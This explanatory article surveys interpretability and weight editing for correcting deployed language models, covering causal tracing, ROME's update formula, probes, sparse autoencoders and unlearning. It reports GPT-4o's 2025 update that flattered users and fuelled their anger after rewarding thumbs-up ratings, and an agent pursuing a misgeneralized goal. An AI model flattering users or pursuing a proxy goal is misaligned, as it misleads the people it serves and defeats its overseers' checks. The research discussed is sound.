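# Whether interpretable, editable internal representations make AI systems easier to correct after deployment

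## What does it take to correct a deployed AI system?

Correcting a deployed AI system means changing what it says or does after people have begun to use it. Most such systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line and rewrite it. A neural network has no such line, so operators have mostly changed its instructions, restricted its output or trained it again. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. If researchers can find the part of the network behind a fault, they may be able to change that part and leave the rest alone. How well this works depends on the kind of fault.

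### Four faults

The simplest case is a wrong fact. Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, but when asked who governs the state in 2024, Meta's language model Llama-2-7B-Chat answers "Wolf", the name of his predecessor. The model's training data ended in September 2022, before the change. The example comes from *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 3,511 questions about office-holders, coaches and owners. Other answers are outdated even though the change came before the cutoff. The same model names Tuchel as the coach of the football club PSG in 2026, although his term had ended before September 2022. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in which a model names the old office-holder when asked a plain question but the new one when the question includes a date. This pattern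 seems to be common. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), models with no training beyond text prediction gave the current title-holder for 4% of prompts about recurring events and a real but older one for 81%. Correcting an outdated answer may therefore require either adding a new fact or changing which of two stored facts the model uses.

A bad habit is a way of behaving that appears across many subjects. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, tends to repeat itself endlessly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises a study by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which 93% of the model's answers ran on until they reached the length limit. Flattery is a subtler habit. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more eager to please, even validating users' doubts and fuelling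 their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings.

Image classifiers are networks that assign a label to a picture. They may rely on spurious rules, which give right answers for a bad reason. For example, a classifier may use the presence of a road to predict "car", which fails when the car is on snow. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of dependence by altering one element of a picture at a time. When they altered the grass, one classifier's accuracy on pictures of croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies did not change.

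The last fault, a wrong goal, arises in agents, which are systems that choose actions one after another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and in every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of this result. The reward was correct throughout, so an operator who checked it would find nothing to fix.

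### How a network holds a fact or a habit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ between a question about Pennsylvania and one about Ohio.

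Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the vectors in a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the step for one layer as

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

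where $x$ is the residual stream. The attention part copies information between tokens, so that "governor" can pick up "Pennsylvania" from earlier in the sentence. The MLP part, or MLP layer, processes each token's vector separately. (Some papers call it a feed-forward network.) Because every part only adds to the stream, researchers can split the final answer into contributions from each part, and many methods for finding facts depend on this.

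Researchers often describe the MLP layer as a store of facts. Its simplified formula is $\text{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where the two $W$s are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function that, roughly speaking, lets strong signals through and damps weak ones. The first table detects patterns in the incoming vector, and the second adds something to the stream for each pattern detected. In this idealised picture, one set of weights responds to "governor" together with "Pennsylvania", and another makes "Wolf" a more likely next word. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single neuron, the smallest unit of such a layer, may respond to several unrelated concepts, and the pattern behind one fact may involve many neurons. Such a pattern, in weights or in activations, is called an internal representation, whether it stands for a fact, a concept, a rule or a goal.

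Nobody puts these patterns there on purpose. In training by prediction, a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. The network acquires facts as a by-product of repeating this over an enormous amount of text. Language models then usually go through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The network writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the program adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, which is itself learned. The CoinRun agent learned from reward alone. It learned a policy, which is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they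 are built".

### The available corrections and how to judge them

An operator who learns of a fault can choose among several remedies. New instructions, usually in the system prompt that precedes every conversation, take effect quickly. Retrieval supplies corrected text, such as a current list of governors, when a user asks a question. An output filter blocks a bad answer before the user sees it, and a rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples and can shift any of its weights. Steering adds a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Weight editing changes selected weights permanently, without general retraining. OpenAI responded to the flattery in GPT‑4o by changing the system prompt first and then rolling the update back, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy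 in GPT‑4o* also lists changes to training and further guardrails.

The right answer to one question is weak evidence that a correction has worked. Seven tests give a fuller picture.

| Test | What it measures | With the governor of Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | "Who governs Pennsylvania?" brings "Shapiro" |
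| Generalization | Whether it gives the new answer to rephrased prompts | "Name the head of Pennsylvania's state government" brings "Shapiro" too |
| Locality | Whether unrelated answers stay as they were | The governor of Ohio stays the same, and Wolf remains the answer for 2019 |
| Portability | Whether the model uses the new fact in further reasoning | "What office did Pennsylvania's governor hold before?" brings "attorney general" |
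| Durability | Whether the correction survives later training | "Shapiro" is still the answer after the operator fine-tunes the model for customer service |
| Reversibility | Whether the operator can undo this correction and keep the others | The operator withdraws the Pennsylvania edit, and corrections for other states stay in place |
| Cost | Data, computing, staff time and delay, plus any extra work for each later answer | One edit against a new training run, or against a lookup at every question |

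Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define the first four measures as percentages in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Reliability is the share of edit prompts to which the model gives the intended answer after all its edits. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts, and portability is the share for questions that build on the new fact. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts to which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one, so a wrong answer about Ohio still counts as a success if the edits leave it unchanged. Ren and colleagues also note that many studies leave out portability, and they add a test of mathematical reasoning because a model can score well on its edits and still lose some general ability.

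Edits need to last because operators keep training the models they have deployed. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning removed some edits, and that full fine-tuning removed a much larger share than LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also made some previously failed edits succeed. Edited facts seem to be easier to erase than facts from the original training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests this is because the original training data contains a fact in many phrasings, whereas an edit typically changes a few layers or relies on one phrasing.

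An operator who has kept a copy of the old weights can always restore it, but doing so also discards every later correction. Undoing a single edit takes more care. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) splits an edited weight matrix into simple components and removes the few largest, which appear to contain the edit. This helps restore the model's original answers. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reverses chosen edits while largely preserving the rest, on the hypothesis that edits remain separable if their number is moderate.

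One clear advantage of weight editing is that the edited model runs exactly as fast as before, while retrieval adds a search to every question. But the comparison should also include the work of finding and checking the edit, which is easy to overlook.

### The case for correcting from the inside

The strongest case for interpretable, editable representations is that engineers could find the one behind a fault, read what it stands for, change it alone, and check that the fault has gone. Amodei compares this to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see how the treatment is going. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that pinpointing the parts responsible for misbehaviour allows precise corrections without "indiscriminate finetuning", although they concede that the methods are laborious and do not yet scale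 well to the largest models.

Editing a model's internal representations can help when it has learned a spurious rule. Suppose a classifier fails on cars with wooden wheels. An operator can fine-tune it on pictures of such cars, but it is hard to know in advance whether it will then recognise a scooter with wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues instead changed the weights of one layer so that the internal pattern for "wooden wheel" led to the same result as the pattern for an ordinary wheel. Across many such edits, with as few as three example pictures from one class, errors in *other* classes often fell by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same examples usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. This is strong evidence for editing internal representations, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers already knew which rule was at fault and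 could mark the relevant object in the picture.

The case has three parts, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. First, a fault must be readable, meaning that people can form accurate beliefs about what inside the network produces it. (This follows Hase's definition of interpretability in *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from 2023.) Second, it must be editable, meaning that changing the representation changes the behaviour as intended. Third, it must be correctable, meaning that the change passes the tests in the table and compares well with the other remedies in the time and resources it takes.

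Reading a model's activations can help identify outdated facts without showing how to correct them. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. It scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while methods based on the model's confidence scored near chance. The probe is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check. But it doesn't supply the updated fact, such as the name of a state's new governor, and the direction it reads in the activations is distinct from the one the researchers used to steer the model's answers.

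Editing can also succeed without a settled explanation of the fault. In the study that Kundu summarises, an AI system traced the endless repetition in Qwen3.5-0.8B to a single direction in two MLP layers and removed it, which raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu repeated the experiment with a different AI system as the editor, and the score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. This second editor adjusted the last step before the output instead of the internal direction, making the choice of words more random and changing how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to stop reasoning. Since both edits reduced the fault, the success of the first is weak evidence that it had found the single source of the repetition.

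It is harder still to establish whether a fault can be corrected. Hase reports from his own experiments that errors are harder to fix than to create, so the field's common practice of testing methods by writing falsehoods into a model may overstate how well they correct errors. Ren and colleagues found that weight-editing methods consistently damaged the core abilities of the language models they tested, and that simple retrieval did better in every condition they tried. Those results concern facts. When the fault is a wrong goal, even checking the correction takes care. Langosco and colleagues had to run extra experiments to establish that their agent was heading right and not, for example, towards the tall wall at the end of the level. An operator who edited the agent and then tested it on the original levels would see it run right whether or not the edit had worked, because the coin was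 on the right in those levels.

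## How do researchers find where a fact or concept is stored, and does that tell them what to edit?

To change a fact inside a network, an operator must decide which weights to change. Locate-then-edit methods try to find where the network stores the fact and edit the weights there. Researchers have become fairly good at finding places that matter to a fact, but those places aren't always the best ones to edit. How much they help depends on whether the operator wants to write in a new answer or remove an old one.

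### Causal tracing on one prompt

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the activations that bring a fact into a model's answer. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". To trace this fact, they run the model in three different ways.

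1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save the residual stream at every token and every layer, which gives them a grid of vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual. They repeat this for every position in the grid.

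The score for each position is the amount of probability that the restored vector brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar prompt where the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one clean vector then recovers much of that loss, the vector must carry much of the information needed for that answer.

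The resulting map has two regions with large effects. One lies in the last layers at the final word of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model reads its answer from there. The other lies in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the "le" of "Needle", where the model has just finished reading the tower's name. Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector at layer 15 on the last subject token recovered 8.7 of them. When they restored only what the MLP layers had added at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. (For these separate parts, researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so the map is less sharp than it looks.)

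A further experiment supported the role of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a vector as before but froze the MLP layers in their corrupted state, so the restored vector could not change their output. Vectors from the lowest layers then no longer restored the answer, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to perform a necessary step. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a subject and add its stored properties to the stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. If so, exactly which layer stores a fact may not matter much for editing.

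### Recall in stages

Causal tracing finds where information is, but not how it gets from the subject to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). They stopped the final token from drawing on particular earlier tokens at particular layers, and measured how much less likely the right answer became.

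The researchers found that recall proceeds in three stages. In the early layers, the model adds many things it has learned about the subject to the vector for the subject's last token. The researchers detected this by converting the vector into a ranked list of words. For "Joe Montana", the top words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words were attributes of the subject, judging by Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the output of a run of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

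Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final token. Blocking this step cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that matches the relation. Blocking the final token's access to the subject at this stage cut the probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer promoted the eventual answer above every other word, while at least one MLP layer did so in only 31.3%.

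Geva and colleagues also found some of the stored knowledge in the attention weights. Attention consists of many separate units called heads, and in 30.2% of the cases in which attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, they found a head whose weights linked the subject directly to that answer. The common description of MLP layers as the store of facts is therefore incomplete. To change the model's answer about who governs Pennsylvania, an editor could intervene where the model enriches "Pennsylvania" with its attributes or later, where it extracts the governor's name, and these choices have different consequences.

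### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Causal tracing needs a prompt with one right answer, which makes it awkward for broader concepts such as truthfulness. Researchers often use probes for these. A linear probe takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, $\sigma$ here squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. The vector $w$ is a direction in the activations. Fitting a separate probe at every layer shows where the information becomes available. But a probe can succeed because the information is present in the activations even if the model makes no use of it.

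Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They became popular because the mixing of unrelated concepts made single neurons look like a poor unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

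$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing $x$ badly and for using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "legal language". The label describes part of the autoencoder, which only approximates the network being studied.

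Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions.

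### The dispute over single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its founding examples. Many researchers had come to believe in superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Cammarata helped to find the circuit in Inception v1 that first illustrated this idea, and now regards that circuit as an example of ordinary generalization.

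The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they can mean different things. About 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures develop from a single starting point. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The count is therefore partly a matter of judgement, since someone has to decide whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

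A companion study relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons do combine unrelated concepts.

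Critics have questioned how far this extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if each neuron is readable. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

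The most useful evidence for editors comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. They used the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The lens averages, over many tokens, how small changes at one layer affect later computation. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

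They also found that changing one fact usually means changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read the fact even though it is spread out. One neuron can also serve several facts. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single neuron contributes "John" to answers about both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Weakening this neuron to correct an answer about the tool might well damage the answer about the Gospel. The 2026 work makes a good case that neurons are easier to read than most researchers had assumed, but a readable neuron can still be a bad place to edit because other facts may depend on it.

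### Does a fact's location predict where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design ROME, an editing method that changes one table of weights in one MLP layer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects averaged over many facts are large in the early-to-middle layers. But Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and found that many seemed to be stored outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Tracing effects peaked in layers 1–3 for some facts and in layers 16–20 for others. If edits work best where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work less well for these facts.

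To test this, the researchers used ROME to write a false answer into the model at each of several layers in turn, from the first to the last. They measured success by the rewrite score,

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain. They then compared the score at each layer with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

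The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers, rather than positive as expected. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing located more of the fact. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from different pieces of information.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation in edit success explained |
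|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

These numbers slightly understate how useful tracing is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer is probably just ROME's failure at the last layer. But tracing also added little on paraphrased prompts, where it had plenty of room to help. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation there, and adding tracing raised that only to 30.3%. The pattern was similar with a second set of facts, with GPT-2 XL, and with another method of locating facts, which sets activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a precise location should have been most useful.

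Perhaps writing a falsehood into a model is simply the wrong task for testing a method that looks for a true fact. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants:

- Fact erasure makes the right answer less likely.
- Fact amplification makes the right answer more likely.
- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the right answer even though noise hides the subject.

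Fact forcing, the variant most like causal tracing, showed the clearest relation. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer, the choice of layer explained 69.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 72.4%. When they fine-tuned five layers, adding it raised the figure from 63.4% to 66.6%. Both gains are statistically significant but small, and operators have no practical need to force facts onto scrambled inputs. They might well need to erase facts, but for fact erasure tracing added at most 0.3 percentage points.

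ROME can work well even though tracing individual facts gives little guidance about where to apply it, probably because a strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the earlier conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable.

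Tracing was still of some use to editors because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others. The study covers only short factual prompts and two models that are small by current standards, and the researchers think it unlikely that interpretability will never improve editing.

### Can a successful edit confirm a location?

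Researchers have often picked a place in a model that seems to hold a concept, edited it, and, if the model's behaviour changed as expected, taken this as confirmation that the concept is stored there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness, using the language model Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

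The starting point was an existing method that fits a probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a "truthful" direction to their output. This made the model more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which initially suggested that the selected heads were special.

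However, the direction for each head came from the same activations as its probe, so a head with a poor probe would also get a poor direction. Wang and Veitch avoided this problem by optimising an edit to favour true answers over false ones while changing only the output of a given set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads, but editing 16 random heads was often just as good. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

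A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited place stores the concept. The experiment covers one concept in one model, and a general tendency such as truthfulness may be easier to influence from many places than a single fact is. But ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J suggests that successfully editing a fact is also weak evidence of where it is stored.

### When the right location helps

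So far, an edit has counted as successful if the model gives the new answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location matters more when success also requires the old answer to be gone. Causal tracing and related methods measure how much each part of a model affects the final output. The researchers suspected that such methods tend to select the later components that extract an attribute and miss the earlier layers that look it up. Editing only those later components leaves the original fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question may still reach it.

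They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned the models to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, changing either only the lookup layers or only an equally large set of weights selected by another method.

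All the edits used a fill-in-the-blank prompt. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful extent, beating the alternatives by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether the facts about the other half came back. After edits based on causal tracing, up to 63% of these supposedly forgotten facts returned, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could also still detect the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of models edited using causal tracing.

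This qualifies the findings of Hase and colleagues without overturning them. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, since edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. Knowing which stage of recall each layer performs did help. However, the advantage in retraining appeared on only one task. When the researchers changed the facts for every athlete in a sport at once, retraining easily restored the old facts whichever parts of the model had been edited, and with a broader set of facts it hardly restored them. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis, with a different procedure for each set of facts.

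All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where the facts really are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored. They further trained two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences. They divided 1,200 such people into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers could then check whether an unlearning method, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, had changed the right weights.

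Existing methods stopped the models from giving out the information, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks designed to bring the information back often worked. When the researchers supplied the true location, even a simple training-based method erased the information well and resisted the attacks. This is good evidence that knowing the correct location would help in removing facts, and also evidence that current methods don't find it. The set-up is artificial, though, because ordinary training doesn't confine a person's details to a preselected set of weights, and facts that are spread more widely may be harder to isolate.

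In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### What an editor can conclude from a location

A peak in a causal trace shows that, for one prompt and one kind of noise, restoring the activations at that point brings back much of the original answer. This doesn't mean that the fact is stored only there, or that an edit there will work better than one elsewhere. Suppose an operator traces a model's answer to who governs Pennsylvania and finds a peak at layer 18. The results from GPT-J suggest that, to change the answer to "Shapiro", the operator should ignore the peak and edit a layer that has worked well for other facts.

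An editor who claims that a place is special needs a comparison, and Wang and Veitch show why it should include equally well-optimised edits at random places. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. One useful check of this kind is to run the method on a network with random weights, because a method that finds a "governor" direction there would probably find one anywhere.

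Finding where information is stored is worth more effort when the goal is to remove it. If a company has to delete a customer's phone number from a model, the deletion has failed if a hidden copy remains, even if the model never outputs the number unprompted. The editor should therefore target the stage where the model retrieves the number, then test whether a probe, a reworded question or a little retraining can recover it.

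An outdated fact falls between these cases. The operator wants the model to answer "Shapiro" however a user asks about the current governor, which favours an edit at the lookup stage. But the model must still answer "Wolf" for 2019, so erasing the old fact completely would create a new error.

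## How is a stored fact rewritten in a model's weights?

To make a model answer "Shapiro" instead of "Wolf" by editing its weights, an operator has to calculate what to add to particular weights. The best-known methods do this with a formula that treats part of an MLP layer as a memory. Other methods train a second network to propose the change, attach a new memory to the model, or leave the model unchanged and supply the corrected fact as text. Each method relies on assumptions about how a model holds facts, and many failures occur where those assumptions don't hold.

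### A weight matrix as a memory

In designing ROME, Meng and colleagues treated the second of an MLP layer's two tables of weights, written here as the matrix $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values:

$$Wk = v$$

The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that the first table produces when the model has just read a subject, such as "Pennsylvania". The value $v$ is what the layer then recalls about that subject. (Vectors are columns here, so the matrix comes before the vector it acts on.)

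One matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values, but the keys overlap. If "Pennsylvania" and "Ohio" activate many of the same neurons, a change to $W$ that gives Pennsylvania a new value will usually also alter the value for Ohio. An edit should therefore produce the right value for one key while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

### The ROME update

Suppose the columns of $K$ are the keys a layer has already learned, and the columns of $V$ are their values. ROME assumes that training has made $W$ the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

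$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly the wanted value $v$ for the subject's key $k$. This is a textbook problem of least squares with a constraint, and its solution satisfies

$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + a\,k^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W'k = v$$

where $a$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the equation for $W$ from the one for $W'$ removes $V$. Writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, this leaves

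$$(W' - W)\,C = a\,k^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + a\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

Requiring $W'k = v$ then fixes $a$, and the update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Nobody has a list of everything a layer has stored, but the formula doesn't require one because $V$ drops out. It needs only $C$, the covariance of ordinary keys, which measures how strongly they point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing, and "rank-one" means that the whole change is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector.

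The column, $v - Wk$, is the gap between the wanted value and the present one. The row determines how much of that gap each input receives. For any other key $x$, the layer's output shifts by

$$(v - Wk) \times \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

When $x$ is the subject's key $k$, the fraction is 1 and the layer returns $v$ exactly. For other keys, the fraction depends on their overlap with $k$, and overlap counts for less in directions where ordinary keys tend to have large components.

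### A worked example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is $k = (1,1)$ and the wanted value is $v = (3,1)$, so the gap is $(2,0)$. Let $C$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Four ordinary keys equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$ would produce this $C$, so the first direction is common and the second is rare.

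Then $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k = 1.25$, which gives

$$W' - W = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns $(3,1)$ for $k$, as intended. The output shifts by 0.4 for the common key $(1,0)$ and by 1.6 for the rare key $(0,1)$. If the editor ignored the covariance by setting $C$ to the identity, both outputs would shift by 1.

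Weighted by how often each key occurs, the total squared disturbance is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$ with the covariance and $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ without it. ROME does less damage overall because it moves the damage towards inputs that are rare in the sample. This is sensible if the Wikipedia sample resembles what users ask about, but if they mostly ask about things the sample hardly covers, the edit may disturb more of their answers than we would expect from this total.

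### Finding the key and the value

To find the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name. It records the neuron activations at the subject's last token, the position that causal tracing had identified, and averages them across the texts so that the key doesn't depend on any one context.

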